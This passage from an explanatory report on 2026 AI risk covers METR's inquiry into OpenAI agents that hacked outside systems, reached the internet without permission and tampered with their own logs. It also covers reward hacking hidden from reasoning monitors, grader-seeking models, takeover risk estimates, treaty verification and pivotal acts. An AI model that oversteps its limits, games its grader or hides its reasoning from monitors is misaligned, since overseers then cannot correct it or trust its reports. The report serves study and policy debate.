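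The investigation had limits. Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were each extremely long, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack; the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. METR found that the AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that the analysts had lied. Embedded evaluators will face the same difficulty whenever a company's models produce more than people can read.

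OpenAI had several chances to step in sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how much this mattered. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In later tests, adding the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

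It is hard to prove that competition caused these lapses, although OpenAI executives had reportedly dismissed warnings months before. But switching on a safeguard that a company has already built is the sort of task busy people put off. A slower company might have avoided this incident without any advance in alignment research.

The agents' behaviour is more worrying than the lapses. Large groups of them spent days on a project nobody had assigned, and many kept going after recognising that it was out of bounds. But they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests they wanted power for its own sake. They tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, always in small, obvious experiments, and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. To take over an AI company, a swarm would have to hide from the staff, survive attempts to remove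 it and win over later models. METR described no such plan, though its investigation stopped at 13 July, before the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems.

Amodei is more worried about the next swarm. In September, he guessed that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tyler Johnson, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the July models already seemed to have reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's own risk policy. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. In August, it said its forthcoming Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities.

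In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions.

### What training had taught the models

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. During one training run, agents whose tools were missing or broken increasingly learned to probe the systems around them, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a single flaw in a task can teach a habit that appears in other tasks.

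Penalising a model when its reasoning shows a plan to cheat can make the cheating harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discloses that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the reasoning that a model wrote out before answering. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the course of training, while words connected with hacking became 61 percent rarer in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

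Suppose the model had hacked 1,000 tasks at the start, and that the number of hacks rose as fast as the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reasoning mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Anyone relying on the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking slightly when it was growing by a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

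This was one small run that did not contribute to any product. The penalty discouraged some words, so the result doesn't show a model plotting to hide anything. But it is bad news for companies that depend on reading their models' reasoning, as OpenAI now does more than before. A rushed team could easily make the same mistake and take the cleaner reasoning as a good sign.

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for models that act on what they think is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their work. Such a model is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it acts exactly like a model that cares about the developers' wishes.

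Højmark and colleagues separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leaders prefer by giving copies of a model opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on made-up documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leaders prefer honesty, and another on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one long training run.

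| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training had made the model much more sensitive to what the grader seemed to reward. The late snapshot was very honest when honesty seemed likely to be rewarded, and its written reasoning often stated this choice explicitly. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues examined an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards what the grader seemed to reward by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Rewarding one kind of cheating may therefore make a model more likely to do whatever its grader seems to reward in general.

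The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. Breaking a promise in a coding exercise is also very different from seizing power. The result is more relevant to safety tests, because a model that tends to please its grader should do well on them as long as it treats the situation as graded. Safety training might remove this tendency, or it might only train the model to match graders' preferences more closely. If a company spent three more months giving such a model the same kinds of test, it could become more confident in the model without making it any safer.

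### What OpenAI did with its pause

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios reported that OpenAI also delayed Astra. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment, separated its test environments more thoroughly and extended its monitoring. When one of the most severe alerts comes in, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to say when a task is broken, stop safely and distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

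All this work took about five weeks, though some of it was unfinished when OpenAI described it. A short delay gives engineers time to do things they already know how to do, such as isolating a computer or sending an alert. The case for a delay of years rests mostly on problems that will take an unknown amount of time to solve, such as telling whether a model really shares its developers' aims or is only pleasing its grader.

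### Greenblatt's plans A to E

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how dangerous AI would be under five levels of political will. More political will gives developers a longer lead time, meaning more time for safety work before they have to go ahead. Under most of these plans, people eventually hand over the work of developing and supervising AI to AI. With more time, they would know more about the systems they were trusting to do it.

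| Plan | Political will | Lead time for safety work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety, with AI advancing slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months | A quick and possibly "janky" handover to AI |
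| D | A small team inside the company cares, with little support from above | Almost none | The team uses limited computing power to reduce the worst risks and prepare a handover that might be safe |
| E | Hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort | None | The best hope is to create more political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent even under the best plan, Plan A, and at 75 percent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one person's judgements, made in October 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

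To get an overall risk, multiply each plan's risk by its likelihood and add the results. If *p* is the likelihood of a plan and *r* is the risk of takeover under it, the overall risk is

*R* = *p*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*r*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>C</sub>*r*<sub>C</sub> + *p*<sub>D</sub>*r*<sub>D</sub> + *p*<sub>E</sub>*r*<sub>E</sub>

Suppose a political campaign makes Plan B ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely. The overall risk falls by 0.1 × (*r*<sub>D</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>). The same shift from Plan E to Plan A would cut it by 0.1 × (75 − 7), or 6.8 points. Plans B and D lie between those extremes, so a shift from D to B can cut the risk by at most 6.8 points. Even a reduction of a few points would matter, because it would apply to everyone alive.

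Making a plan safer also lowers the overall risk. If researchers cut the risk under one plan by ten points, the overall risk falls by ten points multiplied by that plan's likelihood. Better preparation for Plan A therefore achieves little if Plan A is very unlikely. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into plans C and D, which gives a great deal of responsibility to the staff and leaders of AI companies. For example, staff could have fixed the problem of OpenAI's unused monitors under either plan.

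Time accounts for only part of the gap between 7 and 75 percent, because the plans also differ in how much people care. A company in a Plan E world that somehow received ten extra years might spend them making its models more capable, while a determined company might do a lot with nine months. Greenblatt's estimates reflect both time and effort, so a law that provided only time would probably achieve less.

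### A year or two, decades, or no delay at all

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, now that researchers have misbehaving models to study. On this view, the most useful time to slow down is shortly before AI becomes truly dangerous. If his 6-to-12-month guess about a swarm taking over the internet was right, that time has already come.

Lifland would want many years of slower development, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. Evidence from 2026 supports Amodei on the easier problems, such as monitoring and broken tasks, where OpenAI made progress in weeks. The o3 study better supports those who want more time, because it suggests that good behaviour in training and testing may be weak evidence of how a model will behave when nobody is grading it.

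More people could also die if AI is delayed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and slowing down by a year would postpone those cures by about a year. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago.

Whether the benefits of delay outweigh its drawbacks depends on how long alignment takes to solve and how dangerous superintelligence would be without it. Suppose alignment is equally likely to need any amount of extra time up to *N* years, and building superintelligence without solving it has a probability *q* of killing everyone. Each extra year, up to *N*, then lowers the chance of extinction by *q*/*N*. The table shows this reduction in percentage points.

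| Chance of extinction if alignment is unsolved | Up to 2 more years needed | Up to 10 years | Up to 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 45 | 9 | 2.25 |

If superintelligence would end all death on arrival, a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than die during the wait. By that standard, which is very generous to AI, every combination in the table justifies waiting except a fairly low danger with a problem that would take decades to solve. Someone who holds that view has a reason to go ahead, but someone who expects the problem to take decades and puts the danger at 50 percent or more should want a long halt. A delay of Amodei's year or two looks worthwhile even if the danger is 10 percent.

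The table assumes that everybody waits. Amodei also warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the hacking ability of its July agents soon. Anyone could then use such a model to attack deliberately. If a leading company stopped alone, it would have less of a head start in preparing defences. If a careless rival then overtook it, the world might lose both the leader's safety work and the time gained by waiting. A delay shared by rivals would avoid most of this harm, but each would want to know that the others were really waiting.

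## Could rivals verify an agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would want to check how many advanced chips the other had and where they were, what its large data centres were running, whether it was using AI to do AI research, and whether it had any hidden sites. Some of this is fairly easy to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and very few companies can make the chips. But an AI model doing secret research can look much like one answering customers, and a small hidden site looks like any other building.

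*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they were determined enough. Most of the technical methods still needed years of development, but giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if chips can't report their own location, inspectors can count them in person.

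### Counting the chips

A registry would record every advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for new chips because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at those factories.

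Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. Even known owners may not say where their chips are, and Epoch AI's public survey of large data centres had located only 15 percent of them.

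Chips could eventually report their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, so remote location checks need chips that are much harder to tamper with. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for such chips.

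Even a very small undeclared share could support a large project. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and needs about 1.6 kilowatts, including cooling. If all 20.2 million chips had this speed and power use, a hidden project could do the following.

| Share of chips undeclared | Number of chips | Power needed | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
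|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 32 megawatts | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 1.5% | 303,000 | 485 megawatts | 70 minutes | 48 days |
| 5% | 1,010,000 | 1,600 megawatts | 21 minutes | 2 weeks |

Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5 percent of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips are unaccounted for now, which is close to 5 percent. A cheat with 1.5 percent could exceed the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in just over an hour. The estimated times are somewhat optimistic for the cheat because they assume that all the chips work together as well as they would in one building. A single site using 485 megawatts would be very hard to hide, so the cheat would probably split the chips among 50 or more smaller sites.

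### Finding hidden sites

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

| H100s at the site | Cooling equipment visible outside | What has similar cooling |
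|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nearly half of American commercial buildings |

A government could also disguise a large site, perhaps by putting it inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal.

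Electricity use can reveal much smaller sites. Sixteen H100s, roughly the most that the MIRI agreement would allow outside a monitored facility, use about as much power as 20 American homes, day and night. Most businesses use far less at night, so a site with its own electricity meter would stand out. To catch cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, a utility in British Columbia compared the power entering each area with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each grower used about as much power as 16 chips would.

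A cleverer cheat would hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a much larger business. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 operations, spread over two years and split into groups of 16 chips, would need about 131 such hosts. About 235,000 American sites are large enough. If inspectors visit *m* of *N* possible sites at random, they have roughly a (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k* chance of missing all *k* hidden ones. With 5,300 visits over the two years, that chance is about 5 percent. Parshall's more cautious estimate, which assumes that small groups could hide inside very large hosts, is about 6,700 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 by the American workplace-safety regulator.

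Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. A cheat would need only 13 sites for a run of 10^25 operations, and the cautious estimate of the visits needed to catch it rises to about 40,000 a year.

Parshall's method assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity meters. That is reasonable if the US government is looking for a rogue American company, but not if the government itself is hiding the project, because it could falsify the readings or keep inspectors out. To rely on this method in China, the United States would need its own instruments on the Chinese grid and the right to visit any suspicious building.

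### What a known data centre is running

During AI training, chips use a lot of power while they calculate and less while they share their results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this cycle in simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

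They then tried eight ways of hiding a training run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked well, concealing up to 73 percent of five-minute samples. Inspectors who watched for a whole day still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small training tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing power to produce an equally good model. Nobody has yet shown that the detection method works as well in a real data centre. Other work with a regular cycle could also trigger false alarms, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from jobs such as climate simulation.

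Power use is a much weaker guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use faster, less precise arithmetic. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6 percent. But re-running a rival's work means handling its secrets, so both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak them.

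Devices could also limit what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but very slow connections to everything else. The chips could still send text to customers, but the groups couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model together. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus regular inspections for added cables.

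Recording devices are further off. One proposal puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to save samples of the chip's memory, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, but the design is still an outline. Under the MIRI agreement, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check well enough, and inspectors would confirm that those chips stayed off.

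### Checking whether AI is doing the research

Power meters and slow connections are least useful against recursive self-improvement. An AI agent can do research by running an existing model, writing code and launching small experiments. From outside, most of this looks like a software company's ordinary use of AI. Inspectors would need to know which models were running, how many copies of each, and what they were working on. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centres so tightly that model weights can't leave, so that inspectors need to monitor only a known set of sites.

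Resident inspectors, the government equivalent of embedded evaluators inside companies, could examine the logs and question the staff. They could start as soon as both sides let them in. But they would learn valuable secrets, and they might miss a project that the staff kept off the main system. They would also have far too much to read, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. Anthropic redacted METR's report on its research and would probably share even less with Chinese officials.

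Developers could also train their models to refuse work that would break an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of development, but extremely hard for much more capable ones. An inspector would still have to check that the laboratory wasn't secretly using a version without this training.

Whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose, which instruments often can't detect. A hidden project also needs many people. In Parshall's example with 131 hosts, one or two technicians would have to work full-time on repairs, and electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might notice something unusual. Governments could set up reporting schemes and start interviewing researchers almost immediately. But governments can't count on anyone coming forward, especially when an engineer who exposed a secret state project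 could go to prison.

### Why limits on computing power go out of date

As algorithms improve, a hidden project can use fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips two years to train. If the computing needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the same training run would take about 740 chips after three years and 16 after six and a half, even if chips never improved. Governments could lower the legal limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to look for sites that resemble supermarkets, and eventually almost any business. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known data centres does.

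Restricting research would slow this down. Parshall considers a world in which algorithms become only 50 percent more efficient each year. At that rate, it would take more than 17 years for the number of chips needed to fall from 20,000 to 16.

Training no longer has to take place in one building either. In a method called DiLoCo, groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and occasionally exchange updates. But every site needs enough memory for a full copy, so memory limits can make training very inefficient. Parshall finds that a training run of 10^27 operations in groups of 16 chips would need about 1,300 sites with unlimited memory, and nearly 34,000 under the MIRI agreement's memory limit. A country willing to fit extra memory by hand could avoid this problem.

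### Missiles and germs

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads counted on them. Each side watched the other's missile silos by satellite, inspectors visited bases at short notice, and American monitors stayed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left. Scher and colleagues note that each side also shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. Both sides met the limits by the end of 2001.

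Like missiles, AI chips come from a few factories, and inspectors can count them. But a chip can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model in minutes, so inspectors have to monitor its use as well as its location. Small violations also mattered less under START I. If one side had hidden an extra 1.5 percent of its missiles and bombers, it would have gained 24, far too few to disarm an opponent with thousands of warheads. The same share of the world's AI chips might be enough to build a dangerous model.

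The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons the treaty banned. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Countries later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company secrets without reliably catching cheats.

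Germ weapons are hard to inspect for because a small laboratory can make them with the same equipment it would use for vaccines. As long as dangerous AI takes thousands of scarce chips to train, an AI agreement could work much as START I did. If 16 chips became enough, the agreement would be harder to verify, more like the Biological Weapons Convention, and might depend on a defector like Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet germ weapons program.

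### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to a continuing Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have not publicly committed to limit training, count each other's chips or admit inspectors. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had already held a first round of talks before the visit, although Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

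According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House did not define what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). For example, if a swarm of agents escaped from a Chinese company and attacked servers in Europe, Beijing might decide it had nothing to report to Washington.

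The White House also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's brief statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), instead refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference matters little while the two sides are only talking, but a treaty would need a definition that both accept.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition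 of it.

On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington had just tightened its restrictions on AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw as a test of the improved relationship. The Chinese state news agency's headline, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentioned the overall relationship but not AI.

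Bessent announced the most specific promise on 20 November, when he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are hard to verify because an inspector could see an officer at a desk but not whether the officer was making decisions or just approving whatever the computer recommended.

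China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The government would need strong powers over Chinese companies to carry out any treaty, and new laws could provide them. But it could change those laws at any time, and they would not give the United States any right to check compliance.

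The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay suggests that some people close to China's leadership take the danger seriously, though it does not commit the government to anything.

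### Can a pact work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries can reach an agreement without trusting each other or sharing many values. She points out that neither government would benefit from losing control of AI, so they could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work. Wagman thinks this would be easier to negotiate than a permanent speed limit.

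Wagman accepts that no inspection system is perfect. The aim is to make cheating risky and expensive enough that a government would rather comply. In Parshall's formula, a rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is less than *G*/(*G* + *P*), where *G* is what it would gain by getting away with it and *P* is the penalty if it failed. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance of being caught must be at least 95 percent to deter cheating. Inspectors with full access could reach 95 percent in some of Parshall's examples, and going from 95 to 99 percent would take only about 1.4 times as many visits.

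But a country that finished building superintelligence before anyone caught it might be able to ignore sanctions, and a leader who expected this would not be deterred by them. Several of Wagman's warning signs are also hard to see from outside a laboratory, which could, for example, record an AI's work as a person's. Even honest measurements can be as uncertain as METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, so Washington and Beijing could look at the same figures and disagree about whether it was time to stop.

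Others object to the enforcement itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports talks with China but says that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Wagman's pact would need someone to check American laboratories on China's behalf, though it would not need a world regulator. Friedman's objection to Plan A also applies here, since better inspections can't make a government want an agreement.

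Governments could still prepare for an agreement before they want one. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting early on tamper-resistant recording devices, shared data centres for re-running work, and the tracking of existing chips, because these take the longest. The United States could test all three on its own companies without China's cooperation.

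## Who would hold power, and can one actor deploy alone?

Even if inspectors confirmed that both countries were keeping to a limit, somebody would still control the strongest systems the limit allowed. Without a limit, the first group to build AGI could decide alone what to do with it.

Suppose a company concludes in March that its AGI is trustworthy, and expects four rivals to have AGI by December. If it thinks one of them will be careless, it could ask governments to step in, but that might take years. It could instead have its AGI disable the rivals' computers before they finish building AGI. The company's leaders might have good motives, but outsiders couldn't confirm that, or that the AGI was safe. Outsiders would also realize that an AI able to disable every rival's data centre could probably disable an army's communications.

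### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one decisive use of AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that the first builder would have to carry one out, because within about two years five other groups would also be able to destroy the world. A company that built only a weak, harmless AI would not stop them.

His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. He said he didn't advocate this, and that it slightly overstated what a pivotal act would require. The example showed roughly how powerful the AGI would have to be, since it would need to find and destroy chips all over the world.

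Yudkowsky thought no weaker act would work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop rivals whom people couldn't already stop without it. The company would therefore have to trust a system that could kill everyone, so his argument is a poor reason to attempt a pivotal act with today's methods. He now wants governments to stop every developer instead.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that if the world let other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues against AI companies planning to stop the others by force. Such a company would need staff who could tolerate treating the rest of the world as an enemy, and these staff would cooperate badly with outsiders and come to distrust one another. Rivals would learn of the plan from people who left, fear for their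 property and even their safety, and take bigger risks to win. If the company built AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

Critch would accept humanity developing ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies weren't planning it. Companies could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts have mostly given up on persuading governments, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

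In 2026, persuasion worked better than that reader expected. Amodei wrote in June that many policymakers had become more open to action as the evidence of AI's power and risks, above all Mythos Preview's hacking ability, became undeniable. But no government has yet limited how fast AI advances, so a company that expected a catastrophe within a year could still decide that persuasion was too slow. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), suggests spreading the work of changing course across many people and institutions, which would take more coordination than a single act but involve less extreme risks.

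### The unilateralist's curse

A company with good motives can still misjudge its own system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, even if all of them are unbiased and want what is best for the world.

Suppose five companies can each deploy a dangerous AGI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one deploys it is about 41 percent. With ten companies, it would be about 65 percent.

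Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues illustrate with the UN Security Council. The table compares four rules, assuming each company also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

| Rule for the five companies | Chance of deploying a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may deploy | 41% | 0.001% |
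| One chosen company decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Voting looks very good here because the companies make independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance of error would be 10 percent under every rule.

Fear of a rival can also change a careful person's mind. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

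The curse does not apply if only one company can act, although that company may still be wrong. It also disappears if everyone pools their evidence and agrees, or lets a fair procedure decide. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following February. The curse is milder when people can undo a mistake, though the damage may come before anyone notices the mistake.

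Companies can reduce the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a company's decision makes a difference only if none of the others deploys. If the others have all examined a similar system and held back, they probably saw a danger. Suppose five companies start out thinking that safe and dangerous are equally likely, and each independently judges correctly 90 percent of the time. If one judges the system safe and the other four judge it dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is dangerous.

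But a company can't conclude that it should never act, because if every company reasoned that way, their restraint would no longer be evidence of danger. The best each can do alone is to act only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 actors are each right 75 percent of the time, and any actor that thinks going ahead would be good should do so only about 15 percent of the time. This would cut the chance that someone takes a harmful step from 99 percent to about 43 percent, while a majority vote would cut it to under 2 percent. A company at the frontier also has to ask why its rivals have held back, because their restraint is no evidence of danger if they haven't built the system yet.

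Some unilateral acts turn out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such acts more generally. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may do some good where people are too reluctant to act. AI companies are probably too eager to act, because they can earn billions by releasing a product first.

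A vote on AGI would also require deciding who can vote. If only companies able to build it could vote, the optimists would have an advantage, because companies that had given up on AGI as too dangerous would be excluded. Everyone else would be affected by the result without having a vote. Leaving the decision to national laws would not solve the problem either, since the most permissive country would then decide for the world.

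### How AI could make a coup easier

Some people might deploy AGI to take power. In *AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of even an established democracy. The first of their three reasons is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

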